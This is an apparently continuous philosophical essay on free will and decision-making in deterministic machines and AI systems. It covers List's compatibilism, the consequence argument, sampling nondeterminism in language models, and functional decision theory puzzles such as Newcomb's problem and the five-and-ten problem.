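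A simple search program fails List's explanatory test because we can explain it so easily, even though anyone who reads its code can see that it compares moves. Leela's network has a better chance of passing because nobody can yet explain its moves in detail. If researchers ever understand it completely, List could say that it never made choices and only seemed to need describing as if it did, or that the complete explanation still refers to Leela's options and their results. The experiments so far support the second answer, since much of what researchers have explained about Leela's moves is how information about later moves affects the next one.

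## Could a deterministic machine have done otherwise?

Leela may really compare two moves, and the comparison may determine which one it plays, but the network and the position still allow only one result. A critic can therefore say that Leela never had an alternative. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen made the best-known version of this argument about people, and it needs only small changes to apply to machines.

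### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, everything people do is a consequence of the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody controls the laws or what happened before there were people. So, van Inwagen argued, nobody controls what follows from the two together, including their own actions. The conclusion in *A master argument for incompatibilism?* also covers people's thoughts.

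Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out the version that philosophers discuss most. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. "□p" means that p is logically necessary, and "p ⊃ q" is false only when p is true and q is false. There are two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq.

Let P describe the whole world at some time before there were people, let L state the laws of nature, and let Q be any true statement about what somebody does. The argument then runs:

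1. □((P & L) ⊃ Q), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(P ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)), which is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(P ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the past.
5. N(L ⊃ Q), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NQ, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

A computer can be deterministic even if the world as a whole is not, so the version of the argument for machines needs different premises. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction. Let P be the robot's state when somebody switched it on, together with the input it has received since, and let L be its program. P and L together determine that the robot turns left. Engineers had a choice about L, but the robot had no choice about either P or L, and the conclusion is that it had no choice about turning left. Some of the input depends on the robot's earlier movements, but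 the same argument applies to those movements.

Beta is the weak point of the logic. Thomas McKay and David Johnson imagined a coin that nobody tosses, although somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody had a choice about the fact that it landed neither heads nor tails, but somebody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the example and redefined N, so that people lack a choice about a truth only if nothing they could have done might have made it false. The change does little harm to his argument, because nothing that anyone could do now might change the distant past.

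Compatibilists who think people could have done otherwise have usually rejected step 4 or step 6. Some hold that if you had acted differently, the past would have been different. Others, following David Lewis, hold that the laws of nature would have been slightly different. Neither group claims that anyone can change the past or break a law. Cyr and Gilley point out, though, that the past and the laws still seem to limit what a person can do.

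### Frankfurt's reply

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an action without having had an alternative. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black had no effect on what happened, so Jones seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

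This arrangement would be easy to build for a program. A supervisor runs an exact copy of the robot's software a moment ahead of the robot, and takes over the steering if the copy turns right. The copy turns left, so the supervisor does nothing, and the robot turns left by its normal process. We can explain how the robot came to turn left without mentioning the supervisor.

Frankfurt's critics, including Robert Kane and David Widerker, asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If an earlier sign guaranteed the decision, something had already determined it, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones was responsible. If the sign didn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way. The robot example has the same problem, because the supervisor's forecast is reliable only if the robot is deterministic. So Frankfurt's reply will mostly persuade people who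 already think that what matters is how an action came about.

Daniel Dennett used the real case of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett took Luther at his word and still counted the choice as free. List thinks Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List therefore still requires a free choice to have alternatives, and looks for them elsewhere.

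### What an automaton can do

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, needed a meaning for "can" that a program could use. They wanted a program to decide what to do by comparing the actions open to it, and to be able to show that it had these alternatives without denying that it was deterministic. This was the source of McCarthy's method of disconnecting a machine's output. They write

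can(p, π, s)

when, starting from situation s, some series of signals in place of machine p's own output would eventually bring about condition π. Everything outside p works as before. So the delivery robot can turn right at the junction, although it never will in that situation, because the signal for "right" would turn its steering.

The definition has to be more exact when the outside world is unpredictable. Suppose the robot has to pass through one of two gates, and one gate is always open, though which one varies. No fixed series of movements would get the robot through every time, but a machine in its place that could see the gates would always get through. McCarthy and Hayes defined one sense of "can" by whether a fixed series of movements would succeed and another by whether such a machine would, and they did not know which was better.

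Their definition avoids the consequence argument by suspending the rule that connects the robot's internal state with its output. In effect, it treats one of the laws in step 6 as open to change. The robot could not have turned right with that rule in place, and an incompatibilist will object that this is the sense of "can" in question. But that sense is useless to the robot while it is deciding. If it could list only the action it will in fact take, it would have to know which action that is before it could start comparing options.

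Besides cuts at a man's joints and nerves, McCarthy and Hayes consider a cut at an imaginary "organ of will", which sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where all the person's knowledge is. With this cut, someone who doesn't know the President's private telephone number can't dial it, even though he can dial the same digits if somebody reads them out. Even this cut doesn't explain what a person means when she says she cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings.

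They admit that the choice of parts matters too. A Martian might treat all the heads in a room as one machine and all the bodies as another, and would get different answers about what each can do. They reply that dividing the room into people is better, because each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. This is a reasonable answer for people, but it may not pick out each robot as a separate agent if one central computer steers a fleet of them by radio.

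A cut at the output also makes addicts look freer than they are, because some series of nerve signals would lead them to refuse the drug. An older view, held by the philosopher G. E. Moore, has a similar problem. On his view, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, objects that this may be true of someone who could never have made that choice. List thinks the agent must have been able to choose differently, not only that a different choice would have led to a different action.

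### Alternatives at the level of agency

On List's account, an AI system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

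The conditions are meant to match distinctions that courts make. An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three, and a sleepwalker doesn't. List applies the same conditions to machines. He thinks many AI systems already qualify as intentional agents, since we explain their behavior by their representations and goals.

Alternative possibilities are the hard condition for a deterministic machine. List's solution depends on levels of description, that is, on the different ways of describing one system. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a system has four exact physical states, or microstates. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4:

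1 → 3
2 → 4

We can also describe the system more coarsely, so that states 1 and 2 both count as the higher-level state M, state 3 as A, and state 4 as B. In M, the robot might want to reach number 12 and believe that both roads lead there, while in A it turns left and in B it turns right. States 1 and 2 might differ only in the last digit of an internal clock, which the program uses to break ties.

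At the lower level, each state has only one possible future, since the only possible histories are 1 followed by 3, and 2 followed by 4. At the higher level, these become M followed by A, and M followed by B. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, counts an action as possible for an agent if, at the level of agency, it occurs in some history that matches the agent's actual history up to that time. From M, the robot can therefore turn either left or right. This doesn't happen in every system. If states 3 and 4 had both counted as turning left, M would have had only one future.

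List supports this way of talking with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can". On her account, people who say that something can happen always mean that it can happen in view of certain facts, even if they don't mention which. A traveller can fly to Paris in view of the timetable but not in view of her bank balance. List thinks that someone who says Brutus could have spared Caesar means that he could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in his body.

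List's theory does not give alternatives to every deterministic machine. He says it would threaten free will if psychology itself turned out to be deterministic, so that people's psychological states left only one action open. He thinks this is unlikely because people's beliefs and preferences don't determine everything they do, and people sometimes act against their preferences. McCarthy's greedy John never acts against his preference for money. That preference determines his action, so M has only one future in his case.

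This is awkward for List, because an explanation of John's action still starts by giving him two options, and in the later paper List treats such explanations as evidence of alternatives. The two tests therefore give different results for John. The branching test also seems to favour the wrong machines, because a robot that occasionally ignored its goals would have alternatives, but one that always took the road its goals supported would not.

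### Is the openness only ignorance?

If the robot is in microstate 1, it will turn left. Someone who knows only that it is in M can't tell which way it will turn, but that seems to be a fact about their knowledge. Cyr and Gilley make this objection with a video game. A player thinks she can bring about either of two situations from the present one. Then she learns that either of two strings of code could underlie the present situation, that each string leads to only one of the two results, and which string is running. They think she should conclude that she never had a real alternative.

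List replies that determinism is always relative to a level of description, and that it would be arbitrary to judge every level by the lowest one. We don't regard ecosystems or institutions as less real than electrons. At the level of temperature and pressure, a thunderstorm can be likely without being certain, even if the air molecules are deterministic. List thinks this higher-level openness is as real as the weather.

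List is right that the openness is more than ignorance, because two histories would pass through M even if everybody knew the microstate. But that doesn't make both histories available to a robot in microstate 1. Cyr and Gilley can agree that M is real and has two possible continuations, and still deny that this particular instance of M could have led to B. The disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed when we ask what an agent can do. List holds fixed only the facts about agency. Cyr and Gilley point out that this means letting some of the physical past vary, and that List gives no reason to think this is any easier to accept than the older compatibilist replies.

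In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List says that van Inwagen confuses levels when he asks whether agents have a choice about physical facts. This seems too strong, since, as Cyr and Gilley observe, a physicist who presses a button may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in a collider. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model and List's own assumptions to argue that physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

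List has found a sense in which some deterministic machines could have done otherwise, and it is probably close to what people mean when they talk about one another's options. An incompatibilist who wants both futures to be open from exactly the same physical state will not accept it, because a deterministic machine has only one possible future from each physical state, however we describe the machine.

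### Causal control and the exclusion argument

Alternatives would be of little value if an agent's thoughts had no influence over which one it took. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument seems to show that thoughts have no such influence. If the firing of certain nerve cells is enough to raise someone's arm, then her intention to raise it has no effect. In the same way, a computer's voltages seem to leave its goals with no effect on what it does. This argument is very close to step 4 of the case against the machine.

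List answers with an account of causes as difference-makers, which he developed with the philosopher Peter Menzies. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

1. Without the mental state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With that mental state in other similar circumstances, the person would still have performed it.

List's example is his own intention to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't raise his arm without that intention, and with it he would raise his arm even if the room were a little warmer. The exact state of his nerve cells is usually too specific to pass the same test. If the cells hadn't fired in exactly that pattern, they would probably have fired in a slightly different one that carried the same intention, and he would still have raised his arm.

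Researchers can test both conditions in a language model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A tiny change to the numbers representing Texas would presumably have left the answer as "Austin". If so, the difference-making cause was the information about the state, and the exact numbers were only one way of carrying it.

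Kim's supporters can reply that the nerve cells still supply all the force, and that List has only redefined "cause". They are right if they mean that an intention adds no force beyond what the cells provide. But the case against the machine depends on the stronger claim that what a machine's states represent makes no difference to what it does. Experiments of this kind can show that this claim is false.

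Causal control and alternatives are in some tension, because control requires the same mental state to lead to the same action in similar circumstances, while alternatives require that the same higher-level state can lead to different actions. The two are compatible if the branching comes before the intention, so that a person's beliefs and desires leave open which intention she forms, but the intention then reliably produces the action. In the robot, however, the clock's last digit determines which intention it forms. List himself raises the objection that the action might be only a fluke. His later paper suggests part of an answer, because a theory of behaviour may pick out one branch as the one an agent has most reason to take while still treating the others as possible. This helps when the reasons favour one road, but when they don't, the robot has no more control over which way it turns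 than over the digit.

### Language-model agents and what people think of free will

The philosopher Frank Martela (2025) used List's conditions to argue that some existing AI systems have free will. One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes Voyager's next goal, writes a short program to achieve it, revises the program when the game reports an error, and stores programs that work. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain Voyager's behavior is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He makes the same argument about an imaginary assassin drone.

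Martela calls this "functional free will". He distinguishes it from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter the chain of physical causes, and he doesn't claim that either machine is conscious. List broadly agrees but rejects the distinction, because it might suggest that the functional kind is second best. List is also more cautious than Martela, since he offers a way to assess AI systems but doesn't say that any current one passes.

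Voyager is a good test case because its goals and programs exist as text that anyone can read and change. If researchers swapped one goal for another and Voyager then collected wood instead of digging for iron, this would be evidence that its goals control what it does. Martela's claim that no other explanation works is harder to assess. Whether another explanation works depends partly on how much the person explaining knows about the machine, as in the dispute about chess programs.

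Most professional philosophers would not reject the conclusion merely because a machine is deterministic. List found a compatibilist majority in a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2023), in which about 19 per cent of respondents favoured libertarianism and 11 per cent thought there was no free will. These answers concern free will in general, so a compatibilist may still think that Voyager lacks something else that free will requires.

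Other people seem less willing to accept compatibilism, though the evidence is mixed. Carstensen and colleagues (2025) report that people regard free will as incompatible with determinism, whether they think the mind is physical or separate from the body. List cites them for the idea that people commonly picture a free choice as a fork in the road. But in a 2006 study, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a world in which a supercomputer predicts with certainty, long before a man is born, that he will rob a bank. 76 per cent of participants said that he robbed it of his own free will.

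This may be partly because people misunderstand determinism. In 2010 Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that participants who denied free will in a deterministic world also tended to agree that what people there want and believe has no effect on what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this. If many people reason this way, their answers are only weak evidence that free will needs an open future, and the same mistake may affect what they think about computers.

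### Does randomness help?

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so it may seem that they could have answered differently in a stronger sense than the robot. The usual source of this variation is sampling. The model gives each possible next token a score, z, and a program turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73 per cent when T is 1 and about 88 per cent when T is 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the token with the highest score.

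When the temperature is above zero, the program picks each token using a number that looks random but normally comes from a deterministic formula with a starting value called a seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the program makes the same picks. So this kind of sampling does not give the model the alternatives an incompatibilist wants. Engineers could draw the numbers from radioactive decay instead, but readers would not notice a difference in the answers.

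Answers can also vary at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and if it adds another 0.4, it still gets 100. But if it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model adds very long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change its scores. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this may change which one the model picks.

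Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

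He and colleagues traced the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes several requests together. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. When they rewrote the relevant routines so that the order stayed the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This is almost exactly the example of the four microstates. The user's request leaves two continuations open, and the full state of the server allows only one. But nobody would say that the model chose "Queens", because the outcome depended on how many other people happened to be using the server. By List's own test, that number was the difference-making cause, not anything the model represented about Feynman.

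True randomness would not give the model more control over what it does. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, imagined God returning the universe to the moment before a woman decides whether to tell the truth, and letting it run again a thousand times. If she tells the truth in about half of the replays, what she does in any one of them seems to be a matter of chance. Anyone can carry out this experiment on a language model by running the same prompt with different random numbers. The model's reasons, if it has any, are the same in every run, so they can't explain why one run ends differently from another.

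An agent can still have a good reason to use chance. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent does best to pick each with a probability of one third, because any pattern would help the opponent. A machine that worked this out would control the probabilities but not whether it played rock in the third round, and it would have no reason to control that.

### Kane's reply

Robert Kane, a libertarian, tried to show that an undetermined choice can still belong to the person who makes it. List notes that Kane looked for indeterminism within the laws of nature, in quantum events in the brain. Kane thought that most free actions follow from the character a person already has, and that only the few difficult choices that form this character need to be undetermined.

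In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees somebody being attacked in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane supposed that this conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events, so that her choice is not settled in advance. She is trying to do both things, and each effort hinders the other. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

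He supported this with a simpler case. An angry husband brings his arm down on a glass table, and chance events in his nerves leave it undetermined whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, the husband can't excuse himself by saying that it was chance, because he was trying to break it.

The example of the husband is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chance always removes responsibility. The businesswoman's case is harder, because either outcome would count as a success, and nothing about her efforts explains why one succeeded and the other failed. If we replayed her decision with the same motives and efforts, she would sometimes stop and sometimes walk on. Kane accepted that indeterminism makes her less able to carry out either effort. He thought this was worth it because, without some undetermined choices, a person's character would be entirely the result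 of causes that existed before she did.

A random number in a language model usually has nothing like this role, since no effort or reason need support each of the tokens it selects between. Leela comes a little closer in Cruz's puzzles with two equally good continuations. If an atom's decay decided between them, the moves that could follow would support whichever one Leela played. But Leela isn't struggling to play both, and the game doesn't change its network. A machine that learned from its undetermined choices, so that they shaped its later aims, would meet more of Kane's conditions. A deterministic copy could weigh the same reasons just as well, and would lack only the open future that Kane thinks an agent needs to be the ultimate source of its character.

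## How can a machine weigh options when its answer is already fixed?

A deterministic machine that compares options has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will not take. The delivery robot at the junction is going to turn left, because its program and its input allow nothing else. While it is choosing, it also works out where a right turn would lead. Suppose the robot stores a copy of its own program and has time to run it on the same input. The copy gives "left", because it is mathematically impossible for the same program with the same input to give "right".

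People who deny that the robot could have done otherwise usually appeal to the past and the laws of nature. Those might have been different, but the output of a given program for a given input could not have been different. A "logical counterfactual" is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. A machine that chooses by comparing outcomes seems to need such statements, and it is not obvious that they make sense.

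### Why the comparison is not idle

One objection is that weighing options is pointless when the answer is already fixed. Ancient critics of the Stoics argued similarly that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the recovery and the doctor's visit may be fated together.

His reply also applies to the robot. Suppose it estimates four minutes for the left road and nine for the right, and takes the quicker one. The program and the map determine that it turns left, but only because four is less than nine. If roadworks added ten minutes to the left road, the same program would send the robot right.

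In his 2009 talk on choice machines, Drescher points out that reasoning about the action an agent doesn't take can be what ensures that the agent doesn't take it. So a machine can use a prediction of what would happen if it took an action it never takes, provided the prediction is accurate. Accuracy is easy for the robot, because the length of a road doesn't depend on the robot's program. It becomes difficult when something else in the world depends on the same computation.

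### Two copies of one program

Suppose two computers run the same program on identical inputs and cannot communicate. Each must print "cooperate" or "defect", and each is programmed only to get a high score for itself. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 each | 0 for this copy, 5 for the other |
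| This copy defects | 5 for this copy, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Causal decision theory, the most widely accepted theory of rational choice, evaluates an action by what it would cause. Neither copy's output affects the other's. If the other copy cooperates, defecting scores 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0. Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Then the expected scores are:

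cooperate: 3p
defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting has an expected score 1 + p higher than cooperating, whatever p is. A causal decision theorist therefore recommends defecting, and two copies that follow this advice score 1 each.

The case for cooperating starts from the fact that both copies run the same program on the same input, so their outputs must match. One copy can't score 5 while the other scores 0, which leaves 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) generalize this argument in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A copy that reasons this way cooperates, because it takes into account that the other copy is computing the same function.

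Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will almost certainly show it too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first would not have changed the color of the second.

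Drescher reached a similar conclusion by asking whether people can act for the sake of something they can't cause. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics and the state of the universe a billion years ago determine whether his right hand is up now. Suppose he wants that past state to have been one that leads to his hand being up. If he raises his hand, then it was. He thinks he has as much choice about this fact as about raising his hand, even though he doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. In the same way, he argues, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate for the sake of the other player's cooperation, if both are solving the same problem correctly.

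Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, also explains causation through decisions. She holds that one thing causes another if deciding on the first for the sake of the second would be good evidence of the second. But she argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for a goal that lies in the past. Drescher's example may challenge her view less than it seems to, because his fact about the past is only an indirect description of where his hand is now.

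### What each side imagines

A causal decision theorist can reply that the copies that scored 1 did nothing wrong. Each faced an opponent that defected, so it would have scored 0 by cooperating. The copies that scored 3 each faced an opponent that cooperated, and would have scored 5 by defecting.

Whether this reply works depends on what "would have scored" means. Suppose an engineer swaps the signal on one computer's output wire after the program has finished. The other computer is unaffected, so the swap could raise the score from 3 to 5. The causal decision theorist's "what if" describes this kind of change. It makes sense, but it is about changing the signal on the wire rather than the program's decision.

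Suppose a programmer has not yet written the program that both computers will run. Causal decision theorists agree that she should write one that cooperates, because her choice causes both outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that, by the causal theory's own standards, people would often do well to bind themselves in advance to ignore its advice. So the remaining disagreement is about whether a program already running should reason as if it were in the programmer's position.

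The case for cooperating seems stronger when the players are exact copies. The causal argument for defecting compares outcomes that differ only in what one copy does, but working copies always act alike, so they can't produce both outcomes. The argument for cooperating has a similar problem, because it compares two outputs and the program can produce only one of them.

The conclusion also weakens as the match becomes less reliable. Suppose the other machine gives the same output as this one with probability q, whichever output that is. If we treat the match as a dependence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better only if q is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Drescher's own argument assumes perfectly rational players who know they are both rational, and in 2009 he knew of no satisfactory treatment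 of imperfectly rational players.

An ordinary correlation between an action and a bad outcome, however strong, is not enough reason to avoid the action. In an imaginary case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but giving up would not lower anyone's risk. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, seems to recommend giving up. Functional decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, because the lesion does not compute her decision.

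### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published a similar problem in 1969, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Players who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000.

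Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking only one, because they see the predictor's accurate model of the player as like a second copy of the player's program. Causal decision theorists often answer that the game is rigged to reward irrational people. A game could also reward only people who pick the alphabetically first option, but that would not make alphabetical order a good way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose, not how they reach the choice, so anyone can win by being predictably willing to leave the $1,000.

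Their advice is harder to accept if both boxes are transparent and the player can see the million. They and Drescher still recommend leaving the $1,000, because a player who would take it would almost never see a full box. To follow this advice, the player has to act on what would have been in the box, even though she can see what is in it. Drescher admits that this is too counter-intuitive for him to establish in a short talk.

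### The five-and-ten problem

All this advice depends on working out what would follow if a program gave a different output. Ordinary logic doesn't help when that output is impossible, because a contradiction entails everything. If the program in fact cooperates, then "if it defected, it would score a million" and "if it defected, it would score 1" both follow from the facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2017 that functional decision theory lacked a satisfactory account of what would follow if a machine's fixed output were different, and that this was the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. The analogy is fair while nobody knows whether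 the conjecture is true, but a machine with access to its own code may discover its output before it has finished comparing its options.

One way to make such reasoning exact is to add the action as a premise in a formal system and see what the system can prove. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a case where proofs work well. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's theorems, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S is provable, both programs find the proof they need and cooperate, so S is true. The programs can prove this conditional,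 so by Löb's theorem they can prove S.

The same theorem can also lead a program to make a bad choice. *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example. A program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it has access to its own code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is more than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

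Let S be the statement that if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find. The program finds it and takes the five.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program does not take the ten, so the second half of S is also true, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true.
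4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this by following the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

The program's statement "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the program doesn't take the ten. In the same way, "if a lorry is blocking the bridge, the bus is late" is true whenever the bridge is clear, whether or not a lorry would delay the bus. Since the program never takes the ten, nothing happens to reveal how misleading the statement was. A machine can therefore follow sound rules without error and still choose badly, because its rules establish what is true, but not what would happen if it chose differently.

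One fix is to add a rule that the program immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. A consistent program then can't prove what it will do before it has compared its options. But researchers have found situations where this rule leads to a bad choice. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the program crosses because of the rule. By an argument like the one above, the program concludes that crossing would set off the explosion, so it doesn't cross, although it could have done so safely.

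### Two ways to do without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the same problems, doubts that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals is possible, because reasoning about an incoherent world must eventually run into the incoherence. She has described two alternatives.

She calls one of them counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are facts about what the robot did and observed, but none about what would have happened if it had turned right. The choice was open only in the sense that the robot had not yet worked out which way it would turn, so it could ask what followed from each possibility. This describes deliberation well, but it makes choices hard to judge afterwards, because an observer who knows the robot's output no longer has two possibilities to compare. It is also the approach most vulnerable to the five-and-ten problem, in which a program becomes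 certain of its action too early.

Taylor's other proposal is that if the robot had acted differently, it would have had a different program. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything an agent might observe, and one program can't produce two policies. So if the robot had turned right, its programmers would have written different code. This supposition isn't contradictory. It also blocks the bad proof, because a program that supposes it takes the ten no longer assumes that it has the code the proof starts from.

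Critics have objected that this may change too much. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that the left road always pays $10 and the right road $5. A world in which its program turns right despite that experience could be a strange one, perhaps with a right road that pays $100. The outcome in that world is a poor guide to which way the robot should turn in this one. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger for a program built to get the most money to turn right. She found the proposal more promising than logical counterfactuals but did not consider it a finished theory.

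### Keeping both the past and the laws

Causal decision theory has a related problem because it also depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Under determinism, a different choice requires either a different past or a break in the actual laws, which philosophers call a miracle. Gallow shows in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that, under either assumption, causal decision theory seems to give bad advice about a bet.

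Suppose a woman is certain that no miracle ever occurs. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. She should take A. But suppose also that if she had chosen differently, a miracle would have occurred. If she takes A, she wins $10 but would have won $11 with B. If she takes B, she wins $1 but would have won nothing with A. B therefore looks better whichever she takes. A similar bet on the state of the early universe raises the same problem for the view that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently.

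Gallow's solution holds fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. He builds a model with three variables: which bet she takes, whether there is a miracle, and how much she wins. Changing the bet does not affect whether there is a miracle, so if she had taken B, there would still have been no miracle and she would have won $1. A model with the early universe in place of the miracle gives the same result. So he can say that if she had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and also that if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same.

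Gallow can't combine his claims about the past and the laws, because an unchanged past and unbroken laws together entail that she takes A. He allows variables into the same model only if they could take every combination of values, so no model can contain her choice, the past and the laws together. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether the past and the laws would both have stayed the same. It also requires him to give up the plausible principle that if two things would have been true, so would anything they jointly entail. He accepts this, and says he is unsure how someone should bet on the past and the laws together.

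This approach can work for a physical machine, because the robot's stored program and input do not strictly entail that its wheels turn left. A wire could fail. A causal model can therefore include the program, the input and the turn, and show where the robot would have gone if its wheels had turned right. In the case of the two copies, the same method leaves the other copy's output unchanged and recommends defecting. Gallow's account thus helps causal decision theorists explain their "what if" reasoning, but it doesn't explain what would follow if the program itself had a different output.

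### Machines that defy predictions

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the player. The player can't see into the box, which Drescher notes is important. If she could, the contents would reveal the prediction, and she could do the opposite.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) examines devices built to do the opposite of what they are told they will do. One example is a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. Anyone could build such a box, and it is completely deterministic. If red is 0, green is 1 and the entered prediction is p, the box flashes 1 − p. For the entered prediction to be correct, p would have to equal 1 − p, which is true of neither 0 nor 1, so more information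 or a faster computer would not help.

This seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intelligence that knew the position and motion of everything in a deterministic universe could predict the entire future. Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that such a predictor could exist inside the universe. No matter how many past events it knew about, the laws would allow another object to arrive and change the outcome. To rule this out, the predictor would have to know that its list of events was complete, and nothing inside the universe could learn that.

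That limit matters less for a computer in a sealed room, because an engineer may know its state and inputs completely. She can predict its output every time if she keeps her prediction to herself or knows what somebody else has typed in. She fails only when her own prediction is the input, because the prediction then affects the output, and she has to predict what she will predict.

Ismael thinks the same interaction explains what is special about an agent's view of its own choices. Suppose someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so no evidence restricts its answer, and it is free to give the one with the best effects. She argues that a decision is similar, because whatever a person decides, it is true that they decide it. This also helps explain the error in the five-and-ten problem. Either "I will take the five" or "I will take the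 ten" would have come true if the program had settled on it. The program treats a proof about its own action as information about the notes, even though the action still depends on how it compares them.

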